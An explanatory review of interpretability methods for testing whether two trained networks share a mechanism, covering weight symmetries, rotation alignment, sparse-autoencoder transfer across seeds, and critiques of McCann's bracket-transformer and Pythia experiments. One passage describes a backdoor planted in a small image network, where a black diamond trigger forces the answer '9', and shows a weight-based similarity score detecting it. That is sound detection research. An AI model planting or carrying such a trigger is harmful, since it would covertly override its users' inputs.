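# Testing whether two neural networks share a mechanism: verification thresholds and decoy models

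## What it means to say that two models share a mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs, in enough detail that a person could write the procedure down. Most studies analyse one network at a time. Researchers want their results to hold for other networks too, so they often claim that two separately trained models share a mechanism, meaning that the same internal computation produces a given behaviour in both.

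A researcher trains a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, to check whether brackets are well formed, as in "[()]" but not "([)]". The researcher then trains a second copy from a different random starting point. Both copies get nearly every string right, and the researcher reports that they solve the task the same way, which is a small example of a claim that two models share a mechanism.

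Two models can both score perfectly on this task without sharing a mechanism, because the task has more than one solution. A program might keep a stack, storing each opening bracket and checking each closing bracket against the most recent one still open, or it might start by counting. In the single-author preprint *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) describes a small trained transformer that finds the depth of a string (how many brackets are still open) by averaging. Each opening bracket counts as +1 and each closing bracket as −1. One component averages these values over everything read so far, and a later component multiplies the average by the number of tokens. After "([]" the average is 1/3 and the product is 1. For the closely related task of predicting the next bracket, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that a two-layer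 transformer doesn't need stack-like attention, because one that attends equally to every earlier token can generate well-formed strings of any length.

### Networks and the tools for opening them

A network's weights are numbers that are learned during training and then stay fixed. Its activations are the numbers it computes for a particular input. A neuron that computes 2a − b has weights 2 and −1, and on the input a = 3, b = 1 its activation is 5. Many networks then apply a ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves other values unchanged.

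A "seed" is shorthand for one training run from one set of random starting weights, so two seeds are two separately trained copies of one architecture. Neuron 17 in one copy need not correspond to neuron 17 in the other. Trott (2025) notes in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* that an attention head's number within its layer is likewise arbitrary. Attention heads are the transformer components that fetch information from other tokens.

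A transformer keeps one vector for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer reads from that vector and adds its result to it. In the bracket model, an attention head in the first layer might add a pattern that encodes depth, which the second layer then reads. Besides heads, each layer has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that works on each token separately. A circuit is a subset of components and connections said to carry out a behaviour, such as the averaging head and the MLP neurons that turn its average into a count.

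Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also train sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that encodes an activation vector as a few active features from a long list, then reconstructs the vector from them. For a residual stream of 64 numbers, an SAE might have 512 possible features, including one that is active only when exactly three brackets are open.

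Two interventions test what a component does. Ablation replaces its output with a fixed value, usually its average. If ablating one head makes the bracket model get the depth wrong but still name each bracket correctly, that head matters for depth. An interchange intervention replaces the component's output with the output it had on another input. Suppose a researcher runs the model on "((" but gives the head thought to track depth the output it had on "()". If the hypothesis is right, the model should now output a depth of 0 instead of 2.

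### Four senses of sameness

"The same way" can mean at least four things:

- Same outputs: the two models give the same answers, or nearly the same probabilities, on every input tested.
- Same weights up to symmetry: a symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the input-output function untouched, such as reordering neurons, or doubling what goes into a ReLU neuron while halving what comes out. The models match if some symmetry turns one set of weights into the other.
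- Same causal roles: each component of one model has a partner in the other, and intervening on either partner has the same effect.
- Same representation up to a map: some function, the alignment map, translates one model's internal states into the other's. How flexible that function may be is a real dispute. A rotation is a strict choice and an arbitrary function a very loose one.

Two networks whose weights match up to symmetry also match in the other three senses, but matching outputs don't guarantee any of the others. For example, two networks with two hidden neurons each can both compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs, a and b, is 1. The difference network has hidden neurons ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a) and adds them. The sum network has hidden neurons ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(a + b − 1) and subtracts twice the second from the first.

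| Input (a, b) | Neurons, difference network | Neurons, sum network | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | 0 |

No symmetry connects the weights, because a symmetry would preserve the output everywhere, and at a = b = 0.5 the difference network outputs 0 while the sum network outputs 1. The neurons also play different causal roles. Setting either neuron of the difference network to zero makes the output wrong for exactly one of the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the sum network, zeroing ReLU(a + b − 1) makes the output wrong only for (1, 1), and zeroing ReLU(a + b) makes it wrong for every input except (0, 0). No function, however flexible, can translate either network's representations into the other's, because the difference network has the same internal state for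 (0, 0) and (1, 1), which the sum network distinguishes, and the sum network has the same internal state for (1, 0) and (0, 1), which the difference network distinguishes.

These two networks agree on only four inputs. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a recurrent network of four noisy units and a simple feed-forward chain whose input-output statistics match exactly at a chosen delay. Setting the input and reading the output at that delay cannot tell the two apart, however many trials are run, but recording a single interior unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

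Trained networks also diverge without anyone designing them to. He et al. trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether a binary sequence contains an odd number of ones, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. They counted a set of hidden units as carrying the answer if an interchange intervention on it succeeded more than 90% of the time, and looked for the smallest such set in each network. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. They ran the same search on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and five retrained copies of its architecture that differ from one another only in seed. All six were at least 98.9% accurate at completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small needed three attention heads and each retrained copy needed two. The number of heads is a crude summary, and it depends on the 90%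 threshold. At 95%, some of the retrained copies need two heads and others need three.

Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on bracket sequences from 40 random starting points and measured the sum of squared differences between their attention patterns. The average difference was 2.20 or 2.27, depending on the position encoding, compared with 2.85 for random patterns, though every model was at least 97% accurate. When they fixed the first layer to pass on only bracket type and depth, the average difference fell to 0.24. Different attention patterns don't prove that the mechanisms differ, because later parts of a network can compensate, but these results do rule out inferring a shared mechanism from a single attention map.

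### Two ways for a test to fail

A test for a shared mechanism can accept a pair of models that does not share one (false acceptance). For example, a test that only compares outputs would accept the two XOR networks. A test can also reject a pair that does share a mechanism (false rejection). This would happen if a test compared weights entry by entry and was given a network and a copy of it with the neurons shuffled.

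A test can avoid false rejections by passing every pair of models, or false acceptances by failing every pair. A reported pass therefore means little until the same test has failed a decoy, which is a model known to lack the claimed mechanism. A reported failure means little until the test has passed a positive control, which is a pair of models known to be equivalent.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ran such a check on transformers that decide whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms for this task by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and compiled each into a transformer. From each transformer they generated 100 variants with the same algorithm but different architectures and weights, all at least 96% accurate. Their congruity score measures whether one model's internal states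 are any further from another model's than from those of its own variants. The score is 1 when the two distances are indistinguishable and 0 when one is always smaller.

Pairs running the same algorithm scored high. Congruity averaged 0.43 within the group of sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the test can distinguish sorting from counting in purpose-built models. The 0.43 is harder to interpret, because whether two ways of sorting count as one mechanism depends on how finely one describes the computation, which the score cannot determine. Sun and Toneva suggest that a researcher who has shown a large model equivalent to a small one need only interpret the small one. If the test wrongly accepted the two as equivalent, the researcher would apply the small model's explanation to a large model it does not fit.

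Sampling noise alone can cause false acceptance. Circuit researchers usually estimate success rates on a batch of prompts and draw their conclusions directly from the estimates. A study by He and colleagues tested this method on claims that some small set of heads reaches a threshold success rate, when the best set's true rate was half a percentage point below it. The method led to false acceptance 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. This happens partly because the method uses the highest of many noisy estimates.

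### McCann's two test beds

McCann proposes to settle claims that two models share a mechanism with four numerical thresholds, fixed before the analysis, and applies them to models small enough to inspect fully. The main test model is a transformer with 104,448 parameters. It has two layers, each with four attention heads and 256 MLP neurons, and a 64-dimensional residual stream. The task is bounded-depth Dyck-3. A Dyck language is the set of balanced bracket strings, the 3 is the number of bracket types, and the bound here caps reported depth at 8. At every position, the model has three output heads, which are unrelated to attention heads. The first copies the current bracket, and the second gives the depth. The third flags validity, switching from 0 to 1 at the first error and staying there. About half of the training strings are valid and the rest are random, with lengths from 2 to 62.

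McCann trained two cohorts of five models. In Cohort A, seed 0 was trained normally, and seeds 1 to 4 then received its trained input and output weights, frozen so that only the interior could vary. McCann froze these weights because separately trained models also differ in how features are labelled at the input and output, and these differences would overwhelm any comparison of interior weights. In Cohort B (seeds 100 to 104), every model was trained independently, with no shared weights. The runs in Cohort A are not independent, because their interiors must all work with seed 0's labelling. Agreement among them could therefore come partly from the shared weights, and Cohort B is needed to test whether it persists without them.

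McCann chose this task because it is simple enough for every weight to be given a function, but the trained model is messier than a hand-written solution, which needs three attention heads and 15 neurons. In seed 0, an automated circuit search keeps six of the eight heads, all 512 MLP neurons are in use, and the first layer's neurons switch on and off in 67,313 distinct combinations over about 220,000 samples. Even in a model this small, the researcher has to infer the "true" mechanism. The mechanisms of Sun and Toneva's hand-compiled models are better known.

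The other test bed is Pythia-70m, a language model with six layers, a residual stream of 512 numbers and about 71 million parameters. The research group EleutherAI has released nine seeds, all trained on a large text collection called the Pile, and no two share input or output weights. By the parameter counts in McCann's paper, these models are about 680 times larger than the bracket model, not five times larger as McCann states. Trott had compared nine seeds of this model, and of three other Pythia sizes, on a very simple component, heads that attend to the previous token, and found that these heads emerged at closely matching points in training across seeds. This is encouraging for the idea that separate runs converge, but Trott measured only where the heads attend and, as he notes, did not intervene to establish what they do.

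### Does one network have only one explanation?

Saying that two networks share *the* mechanism for a behaviour assumes that each has exactly one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's criteria identify a single explanation of a behaviour. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each on XOR, which was small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. They then tried the two strategies that researchers use.

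One strategy starts with the circuit. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 with zero circuit error (they always gave the right XOR output). For each of these circuits, they looked for ways to interpret the neurons as logic gates whose values always match the activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

The other strategy starts with an algorithm and searches for neurons that behave like its variables. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For one variable and a set $X$ of inputs,

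$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b,s \in X} \mathbf{1}\left[A_{b \leftarrow s} = N_{b \leftarrow s}\right]$$

where $A_{b \leftarrow s}$ is the algorithm's output on input $b$ after the variable takes the value it had on input $s$, and $N_{b \leftarrow s}$ is the network's output after the same swap on the matching neurons. A score of 1 means that every swap had the predicted effect. Testing just two XOR formulas, Méloux and colleagues found 159 distinct placements with perfect scores, and both formulas fitted.

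Some of these explanations differ only superficially. In another XOR network, which they document in full, two of the four formulas that fit are rewrites of each other by De Morgan's laws and use the same neurons with 0 and 1 swapped. Most people would call that one algorithm. Other explanations really do conflict. In one circuit of that network, a single neuron's activation is lowest for (1, 1), highest for (0, 0), and in between for the mixed inputs. The neuron is a NAND gate if the threshold between 0 and 1 is set between the lower two levels, and a NOR gate if it is set between the upper two. Both readings extend to a complete and consistent account of the circuit.

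As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first one. Fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that separates handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. These are all toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, but they place the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the problem goes away.

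They counted explanations within single networks and did not compare networks, but the result seems to have a fairly direct consequence for comparison. If each of two models supports thousands of valid explanations, finding one that fits both shows only that the two sets overlap, which might also be true of unrelated networks. Two researchers could just as easily make the opposite mistake by studying identical copies of one model, reaching different valid explanations, and concluding that the copies differ.

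Sun and Toneva respond by dropping the search for a single correct description. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other, so a test can compare whole families of implementations without naming the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues suggest a more pragmatic option, which is to require only that an explanation predict and control the model, even if it isn't unique. Saying that two models share a mechanism would then mean something like "interventions worked out on one model have the predicted effects on the other", which is a narrower claim but can be checked. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) similarly suggests that there may be no single correct way to break a network into parts, because networks have so many equivalent internal arrangements. Getting the same parts from repeated runs of a method probably matters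 less than whether those parts are faithful to what the network computes.

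## Aligning two models before comparing them

Two networks can compute exactly the same function with very different weights, so a researcher who compares more than their outputs first has to bring them into common coordinates. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) measured the cosine similarity (1 for weights that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones) between language models and versions of them that had gone through further training. The attention weights scored 0.999 to 1.000. Randomly reordering the attention heads in the second model, which doesn't affect what it computes, lowered the score to between 0.07 and 0.15. A researcher who saw only the lower score would probably conclude that the models were unrelated.

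### Changes that leave the function alone

McCann lists five symmetries of the bracket transformer:

- Head permutation: a layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so their order doesn't matter.
- Rotation within a head: a head decides where to attend by taking dot products between "query" and "key" vectors, each 16 numbers long. Turning both by the same rotation leaves every dot product unchanged. The weights that determine what the head copies allow a second, separate rotation.
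- Neuron permutation: the neurons of an MLP can swap places, as *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) sets out for transformers in general.
- Positive scaling: a ReLU neuron's input can grow by any positive factor if its output shrinks by the same factor.
- Residual-stream rotation: all the weights that read from the stream or write to it can turn together.

The two MLP symmetries are easy to check by hand. The network below has two ReLU neurons, and its copy swaps them, doubles one neuron's input, and halves the other's.

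| | First neuron | Second neuron | Activations at a = 3, b = 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | reads 2a − b, output weight 3 | reads a + b, output weight −1 | (5, 4) | 15 − 4 = 11 |
| Copy | reads 2a + 2b, output weight −0.5 | reads a − 0.5b, output weight 6 | (8, 2.5) | −4 + 15 = 11 |

The two networks give the same output for every input, but the mean squared difference between their six weights, entry by entry, is about 12, far above McCann's threshold of 0.001. To undo the change, a researcher can rescale each neuron so that its input weight vector has length 1, then pair up similar neurons. An MLP with 256 neurons has about 10^507 possible orderings, but standard assignment algorithms find the best pairing without trying them all.

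The residual-stream rotation depends on RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root-mean-square size before each layer reads the stream. A rotation doesn't change a vector's size, so rotating before normalising gives the same result as rotating after. *ARO* (2026) shows that this makes the symmetry exact, provided that all the matrices that read from or write to the stream are rotated together. RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, which would break the symmetry, so McCann first multiplies the gains into the neighbouring weights.

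McCann's list could be broader. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) points out that applying any invertible matrix to a head's queries leaves attention unchanged if the matrix's inverse transpose is applied to the keys. A simple example is doubling every query and halving every key, which no rotation can undo. Some position encodings restrict which matrices work, but any invertible matrix works in the bracket model because it adds its position signal to the input.

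Allowing too few symmetries can make an alignment useless. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) reports an attempt to merge separately trained copies of BERT, an older language model, by reordering the coordinates of one residual stream to match the other. The loss barrier is how much worse a blend of two models performs than the originals do on average. It was 4.95 with the coordinates in their original order, and between 7.34 and 9.38 with four ways of choosing a new order. If two residual streams do match, the match is probably not a reordering of the coordinates.

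*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses one orthogonal matrix for the whole residual stream, and matches neurons to neurons and heads to heads. An orthogonal matrix preserves lengths and angles, so it is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The alignment can be computed from activations on shared data or from the weights, or it can be learned by training. McCann uses activations to test whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) transfer between seeds, and weights to test the 0.001 threshold.

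### Fitting a rotation to activations

To fit a rotation from activations, a researcher runs both models on the same text and records the residual stream at one site, such as the output of the first layer. Seed 0's vectors go into a matrix $A_0$ and seed N's into $A_N$, with one row per token, and the researcher subtracts each column's average. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the orthogonal matrix $R$ that brings the second set closest to the first:

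$$\min_{R^\top R = I}\ \|A_N R - A_0\|_F^2$$

The squared norm is the sum of all the squared entries. Expanding it gives

$$\|A_N R - A_0\|_F^2 = \|A_N\|_F^2 + \|A_0\|_F^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(R^\top A_N^\top A_0\right)$$

The first two terms don't depend on $R$, because $R$ preserves lengths, so the best $R$ maximizes the trace term. The singular value decomposition of $A_N^\top A_0$ is $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ is diagonal with entries $\sigma_i \ge 0$. The trace then equals $\sum_i \sigma_i Z_{ii}$, with $Z = V^\top R^\top U$. Since $Z$ is also orthogonal, none of its entries can exceed 1, so the sum is largest when $Z$ is the identity, which gives $R = UV^\top$. If the activations hardly vary in some direction, the corresponding $\sigma_i$ is close to zero and the data barely constrain $R$ in that direction.

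For a two-dimensional example, suppose that four tokens have these vectors:

$$A_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0\\ 0 & 1\\ -2 & 0\\ 0 & -1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_N = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2\\ -1 & 0\\ 0 & -2\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying out and decomposing gives

$$A_N^\top A_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -2\\ 8 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 8 & 0\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

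so $R$ is the first matrix on the right, a quarter turn. It sends (0, 2) to (2, 0) and (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the match is exact.

A fit this good is weak evidence if the rotation has enough freedom to produce it even between unrelated models. The first column of a d × d orthogonal matrix is a unit vector, so it has d − 1 free parameters. The second must also be perpendicular to the first, so it has d − 2, and so on, for a total of d(d − 1)/2. That is 2,016 free parameters for the bracket model (d = 64) and 130,816 for Pythia-70m (d = 512). Suppose a batch contained only 100 vectors, all the same length and mutually perpendicular in each of two unrelated 512-dimensional models. Some rotation would match all 100 exactly, but that would be no evidence that it matches a 101st. The researcher therefore has to fit $R$ on one batch and score it on another.

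McCann doesn't describe doing this. The paper fits $R$ on "a single batch of activations" and then scores the rotated activations, and McCann's summary, *Features of SAEs are universal*, mentions no second batch. For Pythia, the paper gives one figure, 256 sequences of 256 tokens, for both training and evaluating the SAEs, but doesn't specify whether the same sequences were used for both. That is 65,536 vectors of 512 numbers each, far more numbers than $R$ has free parameters, so overfitting probably explains little of the result. But tokens from one sequence resemble each other, so the true margin is unknown. By McCann's estimate, the Pythia rotation analysis takes about five minutes once the activations are stored, so a held-out score would have added little time.

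### Moving a sparse autoencoder between seeds

McCann's main experiment tests whether an SAE trained on one seed can reconstruct the activations of another. The score is explained variance (EV), the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction recovers:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|x_i - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

where $x_i$ is an activation vector, $\hat{x}_i$ its reconstruction and $\bar{x}$ the average. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, predicting the average every time scores 0, and anything worse than that is negative. In the two-dimensional example, using seed N's unrotated vectors as estimates of seed 0's gives 1 − 20/10 = −1, and using the rotated ones gives 1.

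For the bracket model, McCann trained an SAE on seed 0 with eight features per residual dimension. McCann then ran the same 1,024 sequences through all five Cohort A models and applied seed 0's SAE to each model's activations, before and after the Procrustes rotation. McCann ran similar tests on Cohort B, whose members share no weights, and on Pythia-70m, where the SAE came from seed 1 and the activations came from the other eight seeds.

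| Models | EV before rotation | EV after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket model, Cohort A | negative at every internal site | 0.976 to 0.990 |
| Bracket model, Cohort B | −1.53 to −0.58 | 0.965 to 0.987 |
| Pythia-70m | −2.11 to 0.75, depending on the site | 0.85 to 0.99 |

An SAE's encoder responds to fixed directions. In another model's coordinates those directions carry different information, so the wrong features activate and the decoder produces a vector unlike the input. Larger SAEs did even worse, with a low of −6.56 in the bracket model. In Cohort A, transfer without a rotation worked only at the input to the first layer, where the five models share their weights and have identical activations.

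McCann states in the introduction that EV is negative at every internal site in both kinds of model. The detailed results support this for the bracket model, but the negative values reported for Pythia begin only at the output of the third of its six layers. Pythia's lowest score after rotation is at the site before the first layer, where the activations occupy few dimensions.

The jump from negative to high EV is good evidence that the SAEs failed because of mismatched coordinates. It is weaker evidence that the seeds have the same features, since random noise with a matching mean and covariance also scores 0.94 to 0.98 on the bracket model. McCann tested this more directly by checking whether each SAE feature is active on the same tokens in both seeds. Within one seed of the bracket model, the correlation is 0.96 to 1.00. Between seeds, it averages 0.03 to 0.51 before rotation, depending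 on the site, and 0.27 to 0.74 after. In Pythia, it rises from at most 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44. Rotation therefore recovers some of the correspondence between features, but much less than the EV figures suggest.

McCann's abstract also states that the rotation transfers steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In the experiments, McCann only added the vectors unrotated, and they transferred badly in Pythia. *Features of SAEs are universal* predicts that they would transfer better after rotation.

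McCann fits a separate rotation at each site, but an exact symmetry of the weights needs a single rotation for the whole stream, because each layer adds its output to those of earlier layers. In Cohort A, that rotation would also have to leave the shared input and output directions unchanged. A simple test would be to fit the rotation at one site and score it at the others, but McCann reports no such test.

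### Searching for a match between the weights

McCann's threshold for weights requires every weight matrix to have a mean squared error below 0.001 after the best alignment. The alignment search compares seeds 1 to 4 of Cohort A with seed 0. For each pair, it starts from 32 configurations: 16 random head orderings, each with and without a residual rotation. It then runs six rounds of coordinate descent on each configuration, adjusting one kind of symmetry at a time. In the best configuration for each pair, the worst matrix had an error between 0.49 and 0.58.

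McCann then refined the residual rotation using the Cayley transform,

$$R = (I - A)(I + A)^{-1}, \qquad A^\top = -A$$

Any $A$ of this kind gives a valid rotation, so an ordinary optimiser can change the entries of $A$ freely. In two dimensions $A$ has one free number, t, and $R$ turns the plane by 2·arctan(t). The refinement reduced the largest error to between 0.26 and 0.30, which is still more than 260 times the bar.

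McCann concludes in an appendix that the search was adequate and that the remaining error is "real structural disagreement", but concedes in the limitations section that the search misses the rotation found from activations. Some evidence supports real disagreement. The search aligns seed 0 with itself with an error of only 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, although this shows little unless the copy was scrambled first. According to the appendix, all 32 configurations ended in the same narrow range. The largest errors are in the second layer's MLP, so the head symmetries that McCann left out can't directly explain them.

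The Cayley result is a reason to doubt that conclusion, because refining one symmetry could not have halved the error if the 32 configurations had already reached the best possible alignment. The search is also circular, since finding the right neuron pairing requires roughly the right rotation, and finding the rotation from weights requires roughly the right pairing. With a badly wrong rotation, every neuron in one model looks about equally unlike every neuron in the other, and coordinate descent can settle on a poor combination of rotation and pairing. The obvious remedy is to start from the Procrustes rotation and then pair the neurons, which McCann doesn't describe trying. Two layers of four heads have only 576 possible head orderings, few enough to try them all. The Cayley transform produces no reflections, so it can't reach a match that needs one unless the earlier search has already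 supplied it.

Even with a perfect search for an alignment, the comparison might reject seeds that share a mechanism. Ablating two heads in seed 0's second layer has almost no effect, yet their weights are as large as those of useful heads. Training does not push such weights to agree between seeds, and McCann notes that these weights account for a substantial part of the error.

McCann's answer to the idea that more searching would help is a second optimisation, which looks for a rotation that suits both weights and activations. It minimises

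$$\mathcal{L}(R) = (1-\lambda)\cdot \text{weight error} + \lambda\cdot \text{activation error}$$

with λ set to 0, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. No setting met the bar for any pair, and every λ above zero gave a worse result on both errors than λ = 0 did. McCann infers that the best rotation for weights and the best rotation for activations lie in "disconnected basins", with no useful compromise between them.

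The formula doesn't support that inference. At λ = 1 the weight term disappears. At λ = 10 it becomes −9 times the weight error, so the optimiser is rewarded for making the weights match worse, and λ = 100 strengthens that reward. Only λ = 0.1 tests a compromise. The λ = 1 run is the most informative because it minimises activation error alone, which Procrustes can do exactly. McCann reports that this run still ended with a higher activation error than the run that ignored activations. It seems that either the optimiser failed or the code differs from the printed formula, and in both cases the result is little evidence about whether a good alignment exists.

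These results don't show whether the seeds have truly different weights or the search missed a match. McCann also doesn't report what unrelated networks of this size would score after the same search, so it is hard to tell whether 0.28 is close or far. Even truly different weights would not rule out a shared mechanism. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reports low-dimensional structures that persist across training runs, and two seeds could share such a structure while most of their weights differ.

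### A measure that symmetries cannot change

One way out, which McCann suggests but doesn't attempt, is a bar that ignores the residual rotation altogether. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, go further with a score called tensor similarity, which needs no alignment because it compares functions instead of weights, yet is computed from the weights without any data. It works only for networks that compute polynomials. In place of ReLU neurons, these networks use bilinear layers,

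$$f(x) = D\big((Lx)\odot(Rx)\big)$$

where $L$, $R$ and $D$ are weight matrices ($R$ is no longer a rotation) and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. They replace the softmax in attention, which turns scores into proportions, with a product of two attention patterns.

A polynomial has a definite list of coefficients, however the network stores it. Suppose one network has a single hidden unit that computes (a + b)(a − b), and another has two hidden units and computes a·a − b·b. Their weights don't even have the same shape, but both compute a² − b². The coefficients go into a tensor, a table that can have more than two indices, with a row and a column here for each of a and b:

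$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & -1\end{pmatrix}$$

The off-diagonal entries of the first table stand for −ab and +ba, which cancel. Averaging each entry with its mirror image across the diagonal removes them, which makes the two tables identical and raises their cosine similarity from 0.71 to 1.

For two networks with tensors **A** and **B**, tensor similarity is

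$$\mathrm{sim}_M(\mathbf{A},\mathbf{B}) = \frac{\langle \mathbf{A}|M|\mathbf{B}\rangle}{\|\mathbf{A}\|_M\,\|\mathbf{B}\|_M}$$

where $M$ does the averaging and sets how much each coefficient counts. The score runs from −1 to 1, and it equals 1 only if one function is a positive multiple of the other. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues choose an $M$ that makes the score equal to the similarity of the two networks' outputs, averaged over all inputs from a standard normal distribution. With that choice, a² − b² and a² score 2/√(4 × 3), or about 0.58. Because multiples count as equal, a network and a copy with doubled outputs score 1, even though doubling the outputs of a language model makes its predictions more confident.

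A score of 1 guarantees that two networks give identical outputs on every input, but not that they have "identical internal logic", as Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues describe it. For example, one two-layer network might compute abcd as (ab)(cd) and another as (ac)(bd). The definition gives this pair a score of 1 even though their internal computations differ. A deep network's full tensor is too large to write down, so in practice the team calculates the score layer by layer, averaging within each layer. This procedure gives the same pair a score of 0, because no intermediate product in one network matches any in the other. In a blog post that shares the paper's title, *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, the team calls the layer-by-layer calculation a very tight approximation, which may be true of the networks they trained but isn't true in general.

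The experiments mostly track one network through training. In one, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a single bilinear layer on photographs of house numbers, then continued training with a backdoor. A small black diamond in the corner of an image made the network answer "9", which worked 96% of the time and left test accuracy on clean images at 81%. They measured how much more similar checkpoints were within the clean and backdoored periods than between them:

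| Measure | Gap between the two periods |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine similarity of the weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity detected the change without access to the trigger, while output comparisons needed it. The digit-9 figure is less impressive because choosing that digit in advance requires knowing the target. The team calls this cheating in its post unless an attribution method finds the digit first.

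In another experiment, they removed the digit 9 from the training data and later restored it. The part of the tensor for "9" reverted towards its state before the network had learned that digit, then recovered. On addition modulo 113, the score showed that the network was still reorganising after its test accuracy was perfect. On a small two-layer attention model trained on the Pile, the score divided training into sharp phases that other measures blurred. The team did not investigate what those phases correspond to, so it's unclear whether the extra detail is meaningful.

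Checkpoints of one run are an easy case, because training rarely shuffles the neurons. The only evidence from separate seeds is in the appendices. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained five seeds of a one-layer network to find the second-largest of four numbers, under each of nine input distributions, and compared tensor similarity with the similarity of actual outputs. The correlation was above 0.9 for eight distributions and 0.61 for the ninth, in which the fourth number was always −10. Weights that never affect the answer on real data still affect the score. Six of the nine sets of networks got about half the answers right or fewer, because a single bilinear layer cannot distinguish an input from its negative.

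The same issue is more serious for language models, where nearly all possible inputs are gibberish. A commenter on the team's post objected that much of the measured difference would come from behaviour on random strings. The reply was that this is an advantage, and that a different $M$ could weight the score towards a chosen dataset. The reply is reasonable for finding backdoors, but the objection seems stronger when the question is whether models trained from two seeds process text in the same way. Reweighting also gives up some of the independence from data that motivated the measure.

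The main limit is the restriction to polynomial networks, which rules out both of McCann's test beds. In *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, Riggs (2026) trained four language models of about 500 million parameters to test how much this restriction hurts performance. The version with bilinear layers and bilinear attention needed about 4% more training batches to reach the same loss. Allowing for differences in speed and parameter count, Riggs estimates that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than standard attention. Smaller versions did much worse, and the larger ones still contain a normalisation step that isn't polynomial. A researcher could train bilinear bracket transformers from several seeds and compare them without any search, but the result wouldn't apply to McCann's models.

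## Four numerical tests and how trained models scored on them

After aligning two models, a researcher still has to choose what to measure and what score counts as a match. McCann uses four tests, each meant to detect a mismatch that the others could miss.

| Bar | Measurement | Threshold | Mismatch it should catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | average KL divergence between output probabilities | below 10⁻⁴ | the answers differ |
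| Parametric | largest weight error after alignment | below 10⁻³ | the weights differ |
| Causal | correlation of predicted and measured effects of fixing one connection | above 0.99 | the same answers come from different internal routes |
| Predictive | correlation of predicted and measured losses from ablating one component | above 0.99 | the routes match, but the models depend on them to different degrees |

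Each test compares a model with a reference. McCann originally planned to write a bracket-matching program by hand and compile it into a transformer, but couldn't run the compiler offline. McCann instead used seed 0 itself as the reference, with each component labeled with its role. McCann defends the change by arguing that a handwritten program reflects its author's beliefs, which may not match what the trained model does. That is true, but the same possible mismatch means that a handwritten program could have failed the test.

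### The behavioural bar

KL divergence measures how far a model's probabilities $q$ are from reference probabilities $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

If the reference is certain that the depth is 2, the sum reduces to −ln q, where q is the model's probability for depth 2. With q = 0.9999, the divergence is 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, right at the threshold. The divergence test is stricter than an accuracy test. Suppose a model is certain and correct 9,999 times out of 10,000, and gives the correct answer a probability of 0.01 the other time. Its accuracy is 99.99%, but it fails the divergence test because its average divergence is 4.6 × 10⁻⁴.

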